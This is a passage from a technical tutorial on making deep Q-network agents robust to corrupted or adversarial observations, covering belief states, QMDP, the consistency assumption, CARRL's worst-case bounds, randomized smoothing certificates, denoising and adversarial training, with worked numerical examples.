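The sum is the predicted probability of each state after the action, and the factor in front gives more weight to states that were likely to produce the new observation. If the agent observes its rewards, they count as part of the observation.

Suppose a pedestrian is equally likely to be on the left or right, and a sensor reports the correct side 80 per cent of the time. After one report of "left", the belief in "left" is 0.8. If the errors are independent and the pedestrian stays on the same side, a second such report raises it to 0.94 and a third to 0.985. If a policy uses only the latest report, the belief never exceeds 0.8.

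The belief contains everything in the history that matters for later decisions, so an agent can act optimally by choosing a deterministic action for each belief. A best policy of this kind exists, unlike in the SA-MDP. But even three states have infinitely many possible beliefs, and computing an exact solution is practical only for small problems.

The QMDP rule is a common shortcut. It averages the ordinary Q-values over the belief and picks the action with the highest average:

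$$\arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\,Q^*(s,a)$$

This rule needs no new Q-network, but it can lead to a different action than the nominal policy. The table gives invented Q-values for a robot that believes a pedestrian is equally likely to be slightly left or slightly right of its path.

| Action | Pedestrian slightly left | Pedestrian slightly right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer slightly right | 0.95 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
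| Steer slightly left | −0.25 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Steer sharply right | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.825 |

The sharp turn is not the best action in either state, but it has by far the highest average.

QMDP is flawed because it scores actions with $Q^*$, which assumes the agent will observe its exact state from the next step on. In the three-state example, staying in state 1 has a $Q^*$ of 99, because the agent misses one reward and then moves. With random observations and no memory, the agent's belief is one third for each state at every step. Staying then scores $(99+100+100)/3 = 99.7$ and moving scores 99.3, so the agent stays. If it is in state 1, it stays there forever and earns 0. If it remembers its rewards, an agent using the same rule earns 99, 100 and 100 from the three starting states, because it can work out what it needs to know after one step.

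QMDP also gives the agent no reason to gather information. Suppose one of two doors hides a reward of 1, and opening either door ends the episode. The agent can also look behind the doors, for a reward of −0.1, or wait, for a reward of 0. If the agent has no idea which door is right, opening one is worth 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.99$, QMDP values looking at 0.89 and waiting at 0.99, because it assumes the agent will know the right door after one step either way. The agent therefore waits forever and earns nothing.

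### Why a worst case is not a noise distribution

Random sensor noise, such as GPS error, can be modeled as a POMDP because its probabilities do not depend on the agent's policy. Even an adversary could be modeled this way if its function $\nu$ were fixed. Suppose it always presented state 1 as state 2, and states 2 and 3 as state 1. An agent that knew this could move when it observes state 2 and stay when it observes state 1, earning 100 from every starting state.

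But a different adversary is worst for this new policy. It presents states 1 and 2 truthfully and state 3 as state 2, and the agent earns 0 again. The worst observations in an SA-MDP depend on the policy, whereas a POMDP requires the observation probabilities to be fixed before the policy is chosen. A policy found by solving a POMDP for one adversary may therefore fail against another.

An agent can still use memory against an adversary with a limited budget by tracking which states are possible, without assigning them probabilities. Suppose a robot in a corridor reads its position as 3.0 metres, with an error of at most 0.2, so it must be between 2.8 and 3.2. It then moves forward by exactly 0.1 metres, which shifts the range to between 2.9 and 3.3. If the new reading is 2.9, the robot must also be between 2.7 and 3.1, so only positions from 2.9 to 3.1 remain. The adversary can prevent this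 narrowing by keeping its error constant, because the second reading would then be 3.1, which is consistent with every position in the shifted range.

### When the clean optimum is also the robust one

The adversary in the three-state example is unusually powerful, since it can present any state as any other. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that small perturbations rarely change which action is best. They prove that the policy that is optimal on clean observations is then also optimal against the worst adversary. The proof rests on their "consistency assumption of policy", under which any two states within the budget of each other have exactly the same set of best actions:

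$$\arg\max_a Q^*(s',a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \in S \text{ and every } s' \in B_\varepsilon(s)$$

Under this assumption, an agent that knows $Q^*$ picks a best action for the true state at every observation the adversary can present, so it earns its full clean return. No policy can earn more, because a policy combined with an adversary is still only a way of choosing actions in the true states. Robustness would then not reduce the return on clean observations.

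The paper also defines a repeated calculation for the worst-case Q-values of an agent that acts greedily on those same values. Unlike the calculation for a fixed policy, it is not a contraction. A tiny change in the values can change which action ranks highest at some observation, and the adversary can use that observation to force a much worse action in the true state. Under the consistency assumption, $Q^*$ is a solution of the resulting equation.

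In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues replace the assumption with a restriction on the adversary, which may only present observations that have the same best actions as the true state. They call this model the intrinsic SA-MDP. In the three-state example, such an adversary could swap states 2 and 3 but would have to present state 1 truthfully, and the nominal policy would earn 100. This restriction makes the clean optimum robust almost by definition. Zhang and colleagues' example does not contradict this result, because the adversary in it breaks the restriction. The dispute is over how often real corruption breaks the restriction.

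Li and colleagues argue that the exceptions are negligible in complex tasks. They prove that every exceptional state lies within $\varepsilon$ of either a state where two actions tie for best or a state where $Q^*$ jumps and the best action changes. If $Q^*$ is continuous and only finitely many states have ties, the exceptional states have a total volume of at most a constant times $\varepsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs.

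But ties can be common. In Pong, the fire button has no effect during a rally, so every state has at least two best actions and the theorem excludes nothing. The assumption may still hold in Pong, because it compares whole sets of best actions. In a continuous space, ties between two actions usually lie along a boundary rather than at a few isolated points. The exceptions form a band along that boundary, and the band's volume shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon$.

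### One grey level and a displaced pedestrian

The assumption is plausible when each pixel changes by at most one grey level. A noisy screen is not a state of the game, so the game does not define $Q^*$ there. The natural solution is to give the noisy screen the $Q^*$ values of the real screen it came from. This works unless two real screens with different best actions could produce the same noisy screen, which is very unlikely with changes this small.

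Li and colleagues support their claim with clean and attacked screens from Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner that call for the same action. These examples do not measure how often exceptions occur. Their agents' use of single frames is a further complication, because even a clean frame does not show which way a ball is moving. Still, it is hard to see how a change of one grey level could change the best action in these games.

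If so, ordinary DQNs collapse under such attacks because of approximation error. In the 2024 experiments, a DQN's average score in RoadRunner fell from 41,492 to 0 under an attack with a budget of one grey level.

A network can be accurate on average and still be vulnerable to an adversary, as Li and colleagues show with states on a line from −1 to 1. The two actions step left and right, and the rewards make it best to move away from zero. Suppose the adversary can shift the observed state by up to 0.1, and a Q-function ranks the wrong action highest in ten intervals, each 0.001 wide, with centres 0.2 apart. These intervals cover only 0.5 per cent of the line, but every state is within 0.1 of one of them, so the adversary can force a wrong action almost anywhere.

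With exact values, the adversary can force a wrong action only within 0.1 of zero, where it can make a positive position look negative or the reverse. These positions make up 10 per cent of the line, but an agent that starts in one of them can lose nearly all the reward it could have earned. If the agent's steps are shorter than the budget, the adversary can keep turning it back towards zero, so it never reaches the high rewards at either end. An agent that remembered its first step and kept going in the same direction would escape.

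Displacing a pedestrian's observed position breaks the assumption for the same reason. With a budget of 0.2 metres, a pedestrian 0.1 metres to the left of the robot's path can appear 0.1 metres to the right. The robot should steer right, but even with exact Q-values it steers left, towards the pedestrian, because that is the best action in the observed state.

Taken literally, the assumption fails for almost any task with continuous positions. It implies that if steering right is best for one pedestrian position, it is also best for every position within 0.2 metres, then for every position within 0.2 metres of those, and so on. If the possible positions form one connected area, steering right must be best throughout it. The assumption therefore fails somewhere in that area whenever the robot's best action depends on where the pedestrian is.

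The exceptions may still cover a small area. If the pedestrian can be anywhere in a square of 10 by 10 metres, and the best action changes along a straight line across the square, parallel to a side, the affected strip is 0.4 metres wide and covers 4 per cent of the square. A single tie point would affect only about 0.13 per cent. But area is a poor guide to how often the problem occurs, because a robot and a pedestrian who approach each other head-on may spend the whole encounter inside the strip.

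The loss from a position error depends on how quickly $Q^*$ changes with position. If no action's value changes by more than $L$ per metre, a greedy choice based on a position that is wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ metres loses at most $2L\varepsilon$, by the same reasoning as Farahmand's limit for inaccurate Q-values. While the pedestrian is far away, $L$ might be 0.01, and an error of 0.2 metres would lose no more than 0.004 per step. At close range, a few centimetres can make the difference between a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.25. A policy designed for errors of 0.2 metres should therefore have the robot pass farther from the pedestrian than the nominal policy would.

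## Protecting a trained network without retraining it

Several methods can make a trained DQN act more cautiously without changing its weights. The nominal policy uses only the Q-values at the observation. CARRL also considers the other true states that could have produced that observation, and picks the action with the best worst-case value. Smoothing methods average the Q-values over random noise, and denoising methods clean up the observation before it reaches the network.

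### Choosing by the worst case

The worst-case Q-value of an action is its lowest Q-value over all true states compatible with the observation $o$:

$$Q_L(o,a) = \min_{s \in B(o)} Q(s,a)$$

Here $B(o)$ is a ball around the observation, and its radius is the largest error the agent assumes. The robust choice is the action with the highest $Q_L$. Suppose a robot can go straight or swerve, and three true states are compatible with what it observes (the values are invented):

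| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Swerve | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the observation is state 1, the nominal policy compares 0.9 with 0.7 and goes straight. The worst-case rule compares −0.25 with 0.6 and swerves. Swerving is worth 0.2 less than going straight in state 1 and 0.25 less in state 2, but 0.85 more in state 3.

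A rule that averages over the possible states, as QMDP does, may select a different action from the worst-case rule. If the probabilities are 0.475, 0.475 and 0.05, going straight is worth 0.84 on average and swerving 0.67, so the robot goes straight. With the first two states equally likely, averaging favours swerving only if state 3 has a probability above about 21 per cent. The worst-case rule doesn't need any probabilities, which is useful when an adversary corrupts the observations. But it gives an unlikely state as much influence as a likely one, so it can be needlessly cautious for ordinary sensor noise with known probabilities.

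Everett and colleagues also describe a variant that subtracts a sensitivity penalty proportional to the gap between an action's highest and lowest possible Q-values. The gap is 1.15 for going straight and 0.1 for swerving, so the penalty favors swerving even more. With a very large penalty, the agent would choose the least sensitive action regardless of its value, even one that reliably led to a collision.

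### From input ranges to Q-value bounds

Computing $Q_L$ exactly for a neural network is NP-complete, so it is usually too slow for a robot that must act in real time. CARRL instead uses a lower bound $Q_l$, obtained by adapting Fast-Lin, a method for checking image classifiers.

The difficulty comes from the network's ReLU units. A ReLU receives a weighted sum $z$ and outputs $\max(0,z)$, so it passes positive sums on unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. If each input can vary within a known range, $z$ also has a lowest possible value $l$ and a highest possible value $u$. There are three cases:

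- If $l$ and $u$ are both positive, the unit is active and its output is always $z$.
- If both are negative, the unit is inactive and its output is always 0.
- If $l$ is negative and $u$ is positive, the unit is undecided.

The output of an undecided unit has a kink at zero. Fast-Lin encloses it between two parallel lines:

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

To bound a Q-value from below, the calculation uses the lower line wherever a unit's output raises the Q-value and the upper line wherever it lowers it. The network then reduces to a linear function of its inputs, with a coefficient $A_i$ for each input and a constant $\Gamma$. The minimum of a linear function over a ball has a simple formula:

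$$Q_l(o,a) = \sum_i A_i o_i + \Gamma - \lVert \varepsilon \odot A \rVert_q$$

The vector $\varepsilon$ contains a separate budget for each input, and $\odot$ multiplies it with $A$ entry by entry. If the perturbation set uses the $\ell_p$ norm, then $q$ satisfies $1/p + 1/q = 1$. For the max norm, $q$ is 1 and the last term is the sum of $\varepsilon_i |A_i|$. An input with a budget of zero adds nothing to this sum.

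### A small network by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and two actions:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2)$$

$$Q(x,A) = 1 + h_1 - 0.4\,h_2, \qquad Q(x,B) = 0.8 - 0.2\,h_1$$

The observation is $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, so $h_1$ is 0.5 and $h_2$ is 1.5. Action A has a Q-value of 0.9 and B has a Q-value of 0.7, so the nominal policy takes A.

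Suppose $x_1$ may be off by 0.6 and $x_2$ by 0.4. The sum inside $h_1$ then lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so $h_1$ is undecided. The sum inside $h_2$ lies between 0.5 and 2.5, so $h_2$ is active. The two lines for $h_1$ have slope 1.5/2 = 0.75.

For action A, $h_1$ raises the Q-value, so the lower line replaces it:

$$1 + 0.75(x_1 - x_2) - 0.4(x_1 + x_2) = 1 + 0.35\,x_1 - 1.15\,x_2$$

This equals 0.775 at the observation. The input errors can lower it by 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 1.15 = 0.67, which leaves a bound of 0.105.

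For action B, $h_1$ lowers the Q-value, so the upper line replaces $h_1$ and the function becomes $0.725 - 0.15\,x_1 + 0.15\,x_2$. This function equals 0.65 at the observation, and the errors can lower it by 0.15, so the lower bound is 0.5. CARRL therefore takes action B.

*Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes interval bound propagation, a faster but cruder method that keeps only the lowest and highest value of each unit and ignores how the units vary together. The table compares the methods on this network.

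| Quantity | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value at the observation | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Exact worst case | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| CARRL's bound | 0.105 | 0.5 |
| Interval bound | 0 | 0.5 |

The interval bound for A is too low because it combines $h_1 = 0$ with $h_2 = 2.5$, and no allowed input produces both. CARRL's bound is also too low because its lower line reaches −0.375, which a ReLU can't output.

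Splitting the set of inputs tightens the bound. If we bound A separately for values of $x_1$ below and above 1, the lower of the two bounds is 0.159, compared with 0.105 without splitting. Everett describes algorithms that use sampled network outputs to decide which parts of the input set to split. Splitting takes more computation because each part needs its own bound.

### Three guarantees

Everett and colleagues make three claims about the worst-case rule and CARRL.

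The first claim is that the exact worst-case rule avoids a bad action if a safer one is available. If one action is worth at most $q'$ in at least one possible state, and another is worth more than $q'$ in all of them, the rule will not choose the first action. In the robot example, it can't choose going straight, because that is worth −0.25 in state 3 and swerving is always worth at least 0.6. The rule gives no such protection if every action is bad in some possible state.

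The second claim is that CARRL picks the same action as the exact rule if its bounds rank the actions in the same order as the exact worst cases. The two orders are certain to match when no ReLU is undecided, because the network is then linear over the whole ball and the bound is exact.

Otherwise the two rules may differ. In the small network, suppose $x_2$ has no error and $x_1$ may be off by up to 0.6. The exact worst-case values are 0.60 for A and 0.58 for B, so the exact rule chooses A. CARRL's bound for B is also 0.58, but its bound for A is only 0.55, so it chooses B.

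The third claim is the certificate of sub-optimality. Let $s$ be the unknown true state and $a^{**}$ the action with the highest Q-value there. Let $a_C$ be CARRL's choice, and let $Q_u$ be an upper bound computed in the same way as $Q_l$. Then

$$0 \le Q(s,a^{**}) - Q(s,a_C) \le \max_a Q_u(o,a) - Q_l(o,a_C)$$

The inequality holds because $s$ is in the ball, so the best action's value at $s$ is at most the highest upper bound, and the value of CARRL's action is at least its lower bound. The agent can compute the right-hand side without knowing $s$ or $a^{**}$.

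In the robot example with exact bounds, the certificate for swerving is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The largest actual loss is 0.25, in state 2. The certificate is slightly too high because it subtracts the worst value of swerving in one state from the best value in another.

### What CARRL recovered

With an assumed radius of 0.1, CARRL raised the nominal DQN's cartpole reward under attack from 105 back to the maximum of 200. In an earlier experiment by Lütjens and colleagues, uniform noise of up to ±0.25 on all four inputs lowered the reward from 199 to 141, and CARRL with a radius of 0.05 raised it to 180.

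That gain can't come from the guarantees, because the assumed ball rarely contained the true state. Each input has a 20 per cent chance of being within 0.05 of its true value, so if the errors are independent, all four are that close on only one step in 625. The rule may have helped because it avoids actions whose values fall sharply near the observation, which would be useful even when the true state is somewhat farther away.

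In the pedestrian task, a larger assumed radius led to fewer collisions under both the adversary and random noise. The average reward rose until the radius reached about 0.1 metres, and the improvement was largest under strong corruption. Lütjens and colleagues report that CARRL reduced the reward only marginally when observations were clean. In one run with noise of up to 0.4 metres, the robot hit the other agent when it followed the nominal policy, but steered around it and reached the goal when it used CARRL with a radius of 0.1 metres.

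The best radius in the pedestrian task increased with the adversary's budget. It was less closely linked to the level of random noise, and in cartpole the best radius was smaller than the maximum noise. Everett and colleagues attribute the difference to their adversary always picking an observation on the edge of the ball, while most random errors fall inside it.

CARRL worked differently in Pong, where the adversary drew the ball up to 7 pixels too low. CARRL moved the observed ball back up by each whole number of pixels from 0 to an assumed maximum and ran the DQN on each resulting screen. Covering shifts of 0 to 7 pixels takes eight runs and gives the exact worst case over these screens without linear bounds. The agent should then place its paddle near the middle of the possible ball positions. Its score was highest when the assumed maximum was about equal to the real shift, and fell when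 the assumed maximum was larger.

The Pong defence relied on a good deal of information about the attack. CARRL considered only screens on which the ball was higher than observed, which assumes that the direction of the shift is known. Faint pixel noise would leave far too many possible screens to check.

Everett and colleagues also tested the pedestrian policy with accurate observations and another agent that deliberately steered into the robot's path. Assuming some uncertainty about the other agent's position again reduced collisions, because the robot kept farther away from it. The effect on reward was smaller than with corrupted observations.

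### Excess caution

With an assumed radius of 2 metres, the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal, even though its observations were clean. The average reward in the pedestrian tests fell significantly once the radius exceeded about 0.2 metres. Cartpole rewards also fell steeply at large radii.

Lütjens and colleagues suggest that a large ball contains states far from the training data, where the Q-values are inaccurate. Everett and colleagues add that very cautious actions may also take the robot to such states. But even with perfect Q-values, the robot could run away or stop if every action might lead to a collision in some possible state. Robotics researchers call this the freezing robot problem.

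Loose bounds make the problem worse. A larger ball leaves more ReLUs undecided and moves their two lines farther apart. In one scene with a large ball, the lowest Q-value Everett and colleagues sampled for a sharp right turn was 0.3, but CARRL's lower bound was 0.16.

Tighter bounds rarely changed the chosen action at small radii. Everett and colleagues compared CARRL with a slower method that uses linear programming to find bounds at least as tight. Over 60 episodes of the pedestrian task, the two methods chose the same action on more than 99 per cent of steps when the radius was below 0.1, but they differed more at larger radii. CARRL's more conservative bounds helped slightly when the assumed radius was too small and hurt slightly when it was too large.

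A simpler alternative is to treat the other agent as a larger object. In the two scenes Everett and colleagues examined, this was even more conservative than CARRL, giving lower Q-values than CARRL's bounds. The Q-values contain information that a larger outline doesn't, such as how likely the other agent is to move out of the way.

The extra computation is small for networks of this size. On an ordinary desktop processor, calculating the bounds and Q-values together took 0.68 milliseconds in cartpole, compared with 0.24 milliseconds for the DQN alone. In the pedestrian task, it took 1.85 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.30.

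### Assumptions behind the certificate

CARRL's guarantees apply to the network's outputs, and to the real value of an action only if the network has learned $Q^*$. For a network whose Q-values are off by at most $\alpha$, Everett and colleagues lower every lower bound by $\alpha$ and raise every upper bound by $\alpha$, so the certificate grows by $2\alpha$. The chosen action stays the same because all the lower bounds fall equally.

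This assumption is weaker than it seems in one respect, because the network needs to be accurate at the true state but not at the corrupted observation. If its values at the corrupted observation are too high, the minimum over the ball is still no higher than the value at the true state. Values that are much too low at an unfamiliar input in the ball are a problem, because they lower the bound for actions that are safe in every real state. A ball of faint pixel noise around an Atari screen contains many unfamiliar inputs, and Wu and colleagues consider CARRL suitable only for low-dimensional environments.

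The agent also has to assume a radius large enough for the guarantees to hold but not so large that it acts too cautiously. In the experiments, the researchers could try many values and pick the one with the highest reward, but a deployed agent may have only a sensor's data sheet as a guide. Everett and colleagues leave open how an agent could adjust the radius during execution while keeping its guarantees.

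A third problem is that each action may have a different worst state, although the system is in only one state at a time. In the small network, A has its lowest value when both inputs are 0.9, and B has its lowest value when $x_1$ is 1.6 and $x_2$ is 0.1. CARRL chooses B because its guaranteed value is higher. Across the possible states, B can be up to 1.32 worse than A, while A is never more than 0.52 worse than B. A designer who wanted to limit the largest possible loss relative to the best action would choose A.

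Finally, CARRL accounts for an error in the current observation but not in later ones. Like QMDP, it scores actions with Q-values that assume clean observations from the next step on. This may also contribute to the running away, since a detour lowers these Q-values only slightly if the robot could easily return to its goal with clean observations.

The three-state process from the previous section shows how much this can matter. With a discount factor of 0.99, each action has a $Q^*$ of 100 where it earns a reward and 99 where it doesn't. If any state may be the true one, both actions have a worst-case value of 99. An agent that breaks the tie by staying will never leave state 1 if it starts there, and will earn 0.

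The certificate is still correct at every step. Staying is at most 100 − 99 = 1 worse than the best action, and the agent loses exactly 1 each time. By the lost-return identity, these losses add up to $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, the agent's entire return.

If the network equals $Q^*$ and the certificate never exceeds $c$, the total loss is at most $c/(1-\gamma)$. With the robot's certificate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.99, that limit is 30, which is too loose to be useful for a task where the highest possible return is 1.

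### Averaging over added noise

Smoothing replaces the minimum over a ball with an average over random noise. In Wu and colleagues' CROP, the agent takes the action with the highest smoothed Q-value, and the formula given earlier gives that action a certified radius.

The agent can only estimate the averages from a limited number of samples, so CROP uses a lower confidence bound for the best action and an upper confidence bound for the runner-up. The certificate then holds with a chosen level of confidence. It also requires limits on the network's outputs, which Wu and colleagues estimate from a large set of states. They clip any output outside these limits.

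A certified action is stable, but it may be wrong. If a robot ignores a pedestrian at every nearby position, its action has a large certified radius. Smoothing also gives little weight to rare dangers, as in the three-state example, where averaging favoured going straight. Smoothing mainly helps when isolated errors in the network's outputs would otherwise change the action.

The right amount of noise depends on the game. Wu and colleagues used standard deviations of up to 1.0 in Freeway, which tolerates heavy noise. In Pong, values between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all the networks they tested. More noise greatly increased the certified radius in Freeway for networks trained to resist corruption, but barely increased it for an ordinary DQN. So although smoothing can be added to any trained network, it may not make a nominal one much more robust.

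### Guarantees about the return

Besides certifying each action separately, CROP provides three kinds of guarantee about the return. Two of them apply to a policy that adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation and then acts greedily.

One of these is a limit on the average return. Let $H$ be the number of steps, $\varepsilon$ the adversary's straight-line ($\ell_2$) budget at each step and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. If the return always lies between $J_{\min}$ and $J_{\max}$, the attack lowers the average return by at most

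$$\frac{J_{\max}-J_{\min}}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$$

Suppose returns range from 0 to 100 and the noisy policy averages 90 without an attack. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 100 steps, an attack could lower that average by up to 80, so the guaranteed average is only 10.

The other guarantee concerns percentiles and is much tighter. The $p$-th percentile of the return under attack is at least as high as the $p'$-th percentile without one, where

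$$p' = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{H}}{\sigma}\right)$$

With the same numbers, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the returns without an attack. For example, if 84 per cent of the runs without an attack score 80 or more, the median under attack is at least 80.

Longer episodes weaken this guarantee. At 1,000 steps, the relevant percentile drops from 16 to 0.08, so the guarantee depends on the worst run in more than a thousand. Larger budgets also weaken it. In this example, changing every Atari pixel by one grey level would be a change of more than six standard deviations after a single step.

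CROP's third guarantee is an absolute minimum return for the smoothed policy. For a given budget, the method finds which actions the adversary could cause in each state, follows every resulting branch of the game and reports the lowest return. This requires a deterministic environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. The number of branches can also grow exponentially. If the adversary can choose between two actions at 20 different steps, there may be about a million trajectories, although merging repeated states and pruning branches that cannot produce the lowest return can reduce the work.

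Wu and colleagues compared these guarantees with returns under PGD attacks. The measured returns were never below the certified minimum. For robustly trained networks in Freeway, the measured returns matched the certified minimum over a wide range of budgets. In Pong, the branching method gave useful guarantees only for small budgets.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, address an adversary that adapts during the episode. Standard smoothing proofs come from image classification, where the attacker chooses one fixed change. In reinforcement learning, the attacker can observe the agent's earlier states and actions before deciding how to use the rest of its perturbation budget. Later perturbations can therefore depend on the earlier random noise, so the standard proof no longer applies.

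The solution uses an adapted version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about telling two probability distributions apart. An adversary gains nothing by choosing randomly, because some fixed set of choices is at least as harmful. The proof then compares any remaining adaptive adversary with a simple one that uses its whole budget on one coordinate of the first observation. This comparison gives a valid lower bound, but attacking the first observation isn't necessarily the best strategy against a particular policy.

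For Gaussian noise, the resulting guarantee has a simple form. Suppose the noisy policy reaches some target return in a share $p$ of runs without an attack, and the adversary has a total straight-line budget of $B$ for the whole episode. Under attack, the share is still at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

If a robot reaches its goal in 95 per cent of noisy runs, and $B$ equals $\sigma$, it still reaches it in at least 74 per cent under attack. This holds even if the policy changes its action at many steps. But $B$ covers the entire episode, so spreading it evenly over 100 steps allows a change of only $\sigma/10$ per step.

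### Certifying cautious objectives

An average can hide occasional disasters, so a designer may prefer to certify a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, from September 2026, does this with the exponential utility of the return $X$:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta X}\right], \qquad \beta < 0$$

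Suppose one policy always earns 1 and another earns 0 or 2.2 with equal probability. The second has the higher average, 1.1, but with $\beta = -1$ its utility is about 0.59, compared with 1 for the first. The measure penalises variation more as $\beta$ becomes more negative.

The method considers every distribution of trajectories within a certain distance of the distribution without an attack. This set includes every distribution the adversary can produce and some it can't, so the lowest utility in the set is a lower bound on the utility under attack. This bound is much easier to compute than the exact worst case. The method estimates it from sampled runs, so it holds only with high probability.

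To relate the adversary's budget to this distance, the paper assumes that the attack alters only the observation of the initial state, on the grounds that the first error affects later states and actions. The adaptive proof of Kumar and colleagues supports a similar simplification for the probability of reaching a target return. For exponential utility, the paper assumes the simplification, so its derivation doesn't directly cover an agent that receives a corrupted observation at every step.

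The experiments also varied the agents' risk aversion during training, which increases as $\beta$ becomes more negative. In a simulated lunar landing task, certified bounds improved as $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, but fell at −0.8. The improvement may be because, as in a machine-maintenance task, more risk-averse agents act earlier. They repaired the machine at an earlier stage of wear, so a slightly wrong reading was less likely to change their decision. Extreme risk aversion led to too many repairs, much like CARRL's excessive detours at a large radius. The certified bounds are guaranteed minimums, and a policy with a higher minimum doesn't necessarily get more reward under an actual attack.

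### Cleaning the observation first

Denoising changes the network's input but not its decision rule. A separate model estimates the true state, and the DQN acts on the estimate as if it were exact. Sun and Zheng's diffusion model, described earlier, restored most of an ordinary DQN's Pong score. The Diffusion Model-Based Predictor (DMBP) does the same kind of denoising for tasks whose input is a list of state variables instead of an image.

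This approach suits off-distribution error because the DQN already has good Q-values for the clean screen. CARRL handles the same corruption less well because the ball of inputs it considers includes all the unfamiliar screens around the observation.

Wrong-state error is harder to remove. A denoiser that compares a reading with earlier observations and actions may detect that a pedestrian's sudden half-metre jump is false, but it may miss a constant bias.

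When several true states are possible, a single estimate discards all but one. In the example with three states, a denoiser that returned the most likely state would return state 1 or state 2. The robot would then go straight, despite a 5 per cent chance that it is in state 3. If the denoiser instead produced several plausible states, the agent could compute each action's Q-value in all of them and then average the values or take the minimum.

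That minimum would not be a certificate, because the sampled states may not include the true one. CARRL's guarantee relies on a fixed ball around the observation. If someone could prove that the denoiser's estimate is always within a certain distance of the true state, CARRL could use a ball of that radius around the estimate. If this ball were smaller than the one around the observation, the robot would be less likely to run from its goal.

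## Training a Q-network to withstand corrupted observations

Robust training changes the network's weights, whereas CARRL and smoothing change how an agent uses a trained network. After robust training, the agent can take the action with the highest Q-value and still play well under corruption. This adds no computation during execution, but training takes longer and covers only the corruption its designers chose.

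### Perturbed frames in the replay buffer

The obvious way to prepare a DQN for corrupted observations is to train it on some. Behzadan and Munir tried this in 2017, in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*. During training, an attacker perturbs some frames, the agent acts on them, and the perturbed frames go into the replay buffer with the actions and rewards that followed. This approach, called adversarial training, is a standard defence for image classifiers.

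According to Zhang and colleagues, Behzadan and Munir raised a DQN's Pong score under attack from −21 to −5, but found that the agent had trouble adapting to the attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested the method themselves, attacking half of the training frames. Their test used the same PGD attack that had defeated their ordinary DQN, with a budget of one grey level.

| Game | Clean return, ordinary DQN | Clean return, perturbed frames in training | Corrupted return, ordinary DQN | Corrupted return, perturbed frames in training |
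|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 10.1 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BankHeist | 1308.4 | 1126.0 | 56.4 | 9.4 |

The perturbed frames lowered the clean return in all three games and didn't raise the corrupted return in any of them. PPO agents trained under attack did even worse. On the simulated robot Hopper, the clean return fell from 3168 to 174 when half of the training steps were attacked.

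Zhang and colleagues call this kind of training unstable but don't explain in detail why it fails. Two likely reasons are that a DQN, unlike an image classifier, has no fixed labels and produces its own training data. A perturbed picture of a cat keeps the label "cat" however badly the classifier does. But if an attacker makes a DQN in a game like Pong move the paddle the wrong way half the time, it seldom returns the ball, so the replay buffer contains few long rallies from which it could learn good play.

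Corrupted observations also distort the training targets. Each target includes the network's highest Q-value at the next observation, which the attacker may also have perturbed. Suppose the best action there has a true value of 0.5, but the perturbation raises the estimate for a poor action to 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no immediate reward, the target is 0.72 when it should be 0.45. The update then passes this error back to the previous state.

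Stored perturbations also go out of date. The attacker computes each one against the network's current weights, but the network may train on it many thousands of steps later. By then a different perturbation would do more harm, so the network learns to resist attacks on its earlier weights.

One way to avoid the moving targets is to separate learning the values from choosing the actions. Fischer and colleagues (2019) did this by training a second network to imitate a Q-network's choices, using defences from image classification. According to the scores quoted by Zhang and colleagues, the second network scored 32.9 in Freeway on clean frames and 32.5 under a weaker, four-step attack. In BankHeist it scored only 239 on clean frames, less than a fifth of an ordinary DQN's score.

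### SA-DQN's loss, term by term

SA-DQN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, keeps corrupted frames out of the replay buffer. The agent plays on clean observations during training, and its targets come from clean observations. Corruption enters only through a penalty added to the usual loss. For a batch of $N$ recorded steps, the full loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,\text{TD}_i + \kappa \max\big\{\,m_i,\,-c\,\big\}\Big]$$

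$$m_i = \max_{\hat s \in B(s_i)}\;\max_{a \neq a_i^*}\;\big[\,Q(\hat s,a) - Q(\hat s,a_i^*)\,\big]$$

The term $\text{TD}_i$ is the ordinary DQN loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the target. Zhang and colleagues use the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones.

The action $a_i^*$ has the highest Q-value at the clean observation $s_i$. The difference in square brackets is another action's Q-value minus that of $a_i^*$ at a corrupted observation $\hat s$, and $m_i$ is the largest such difference over all other actions and all observations in the perturbation set. If $m_i$ is negative, no allowed corruption can change the action.

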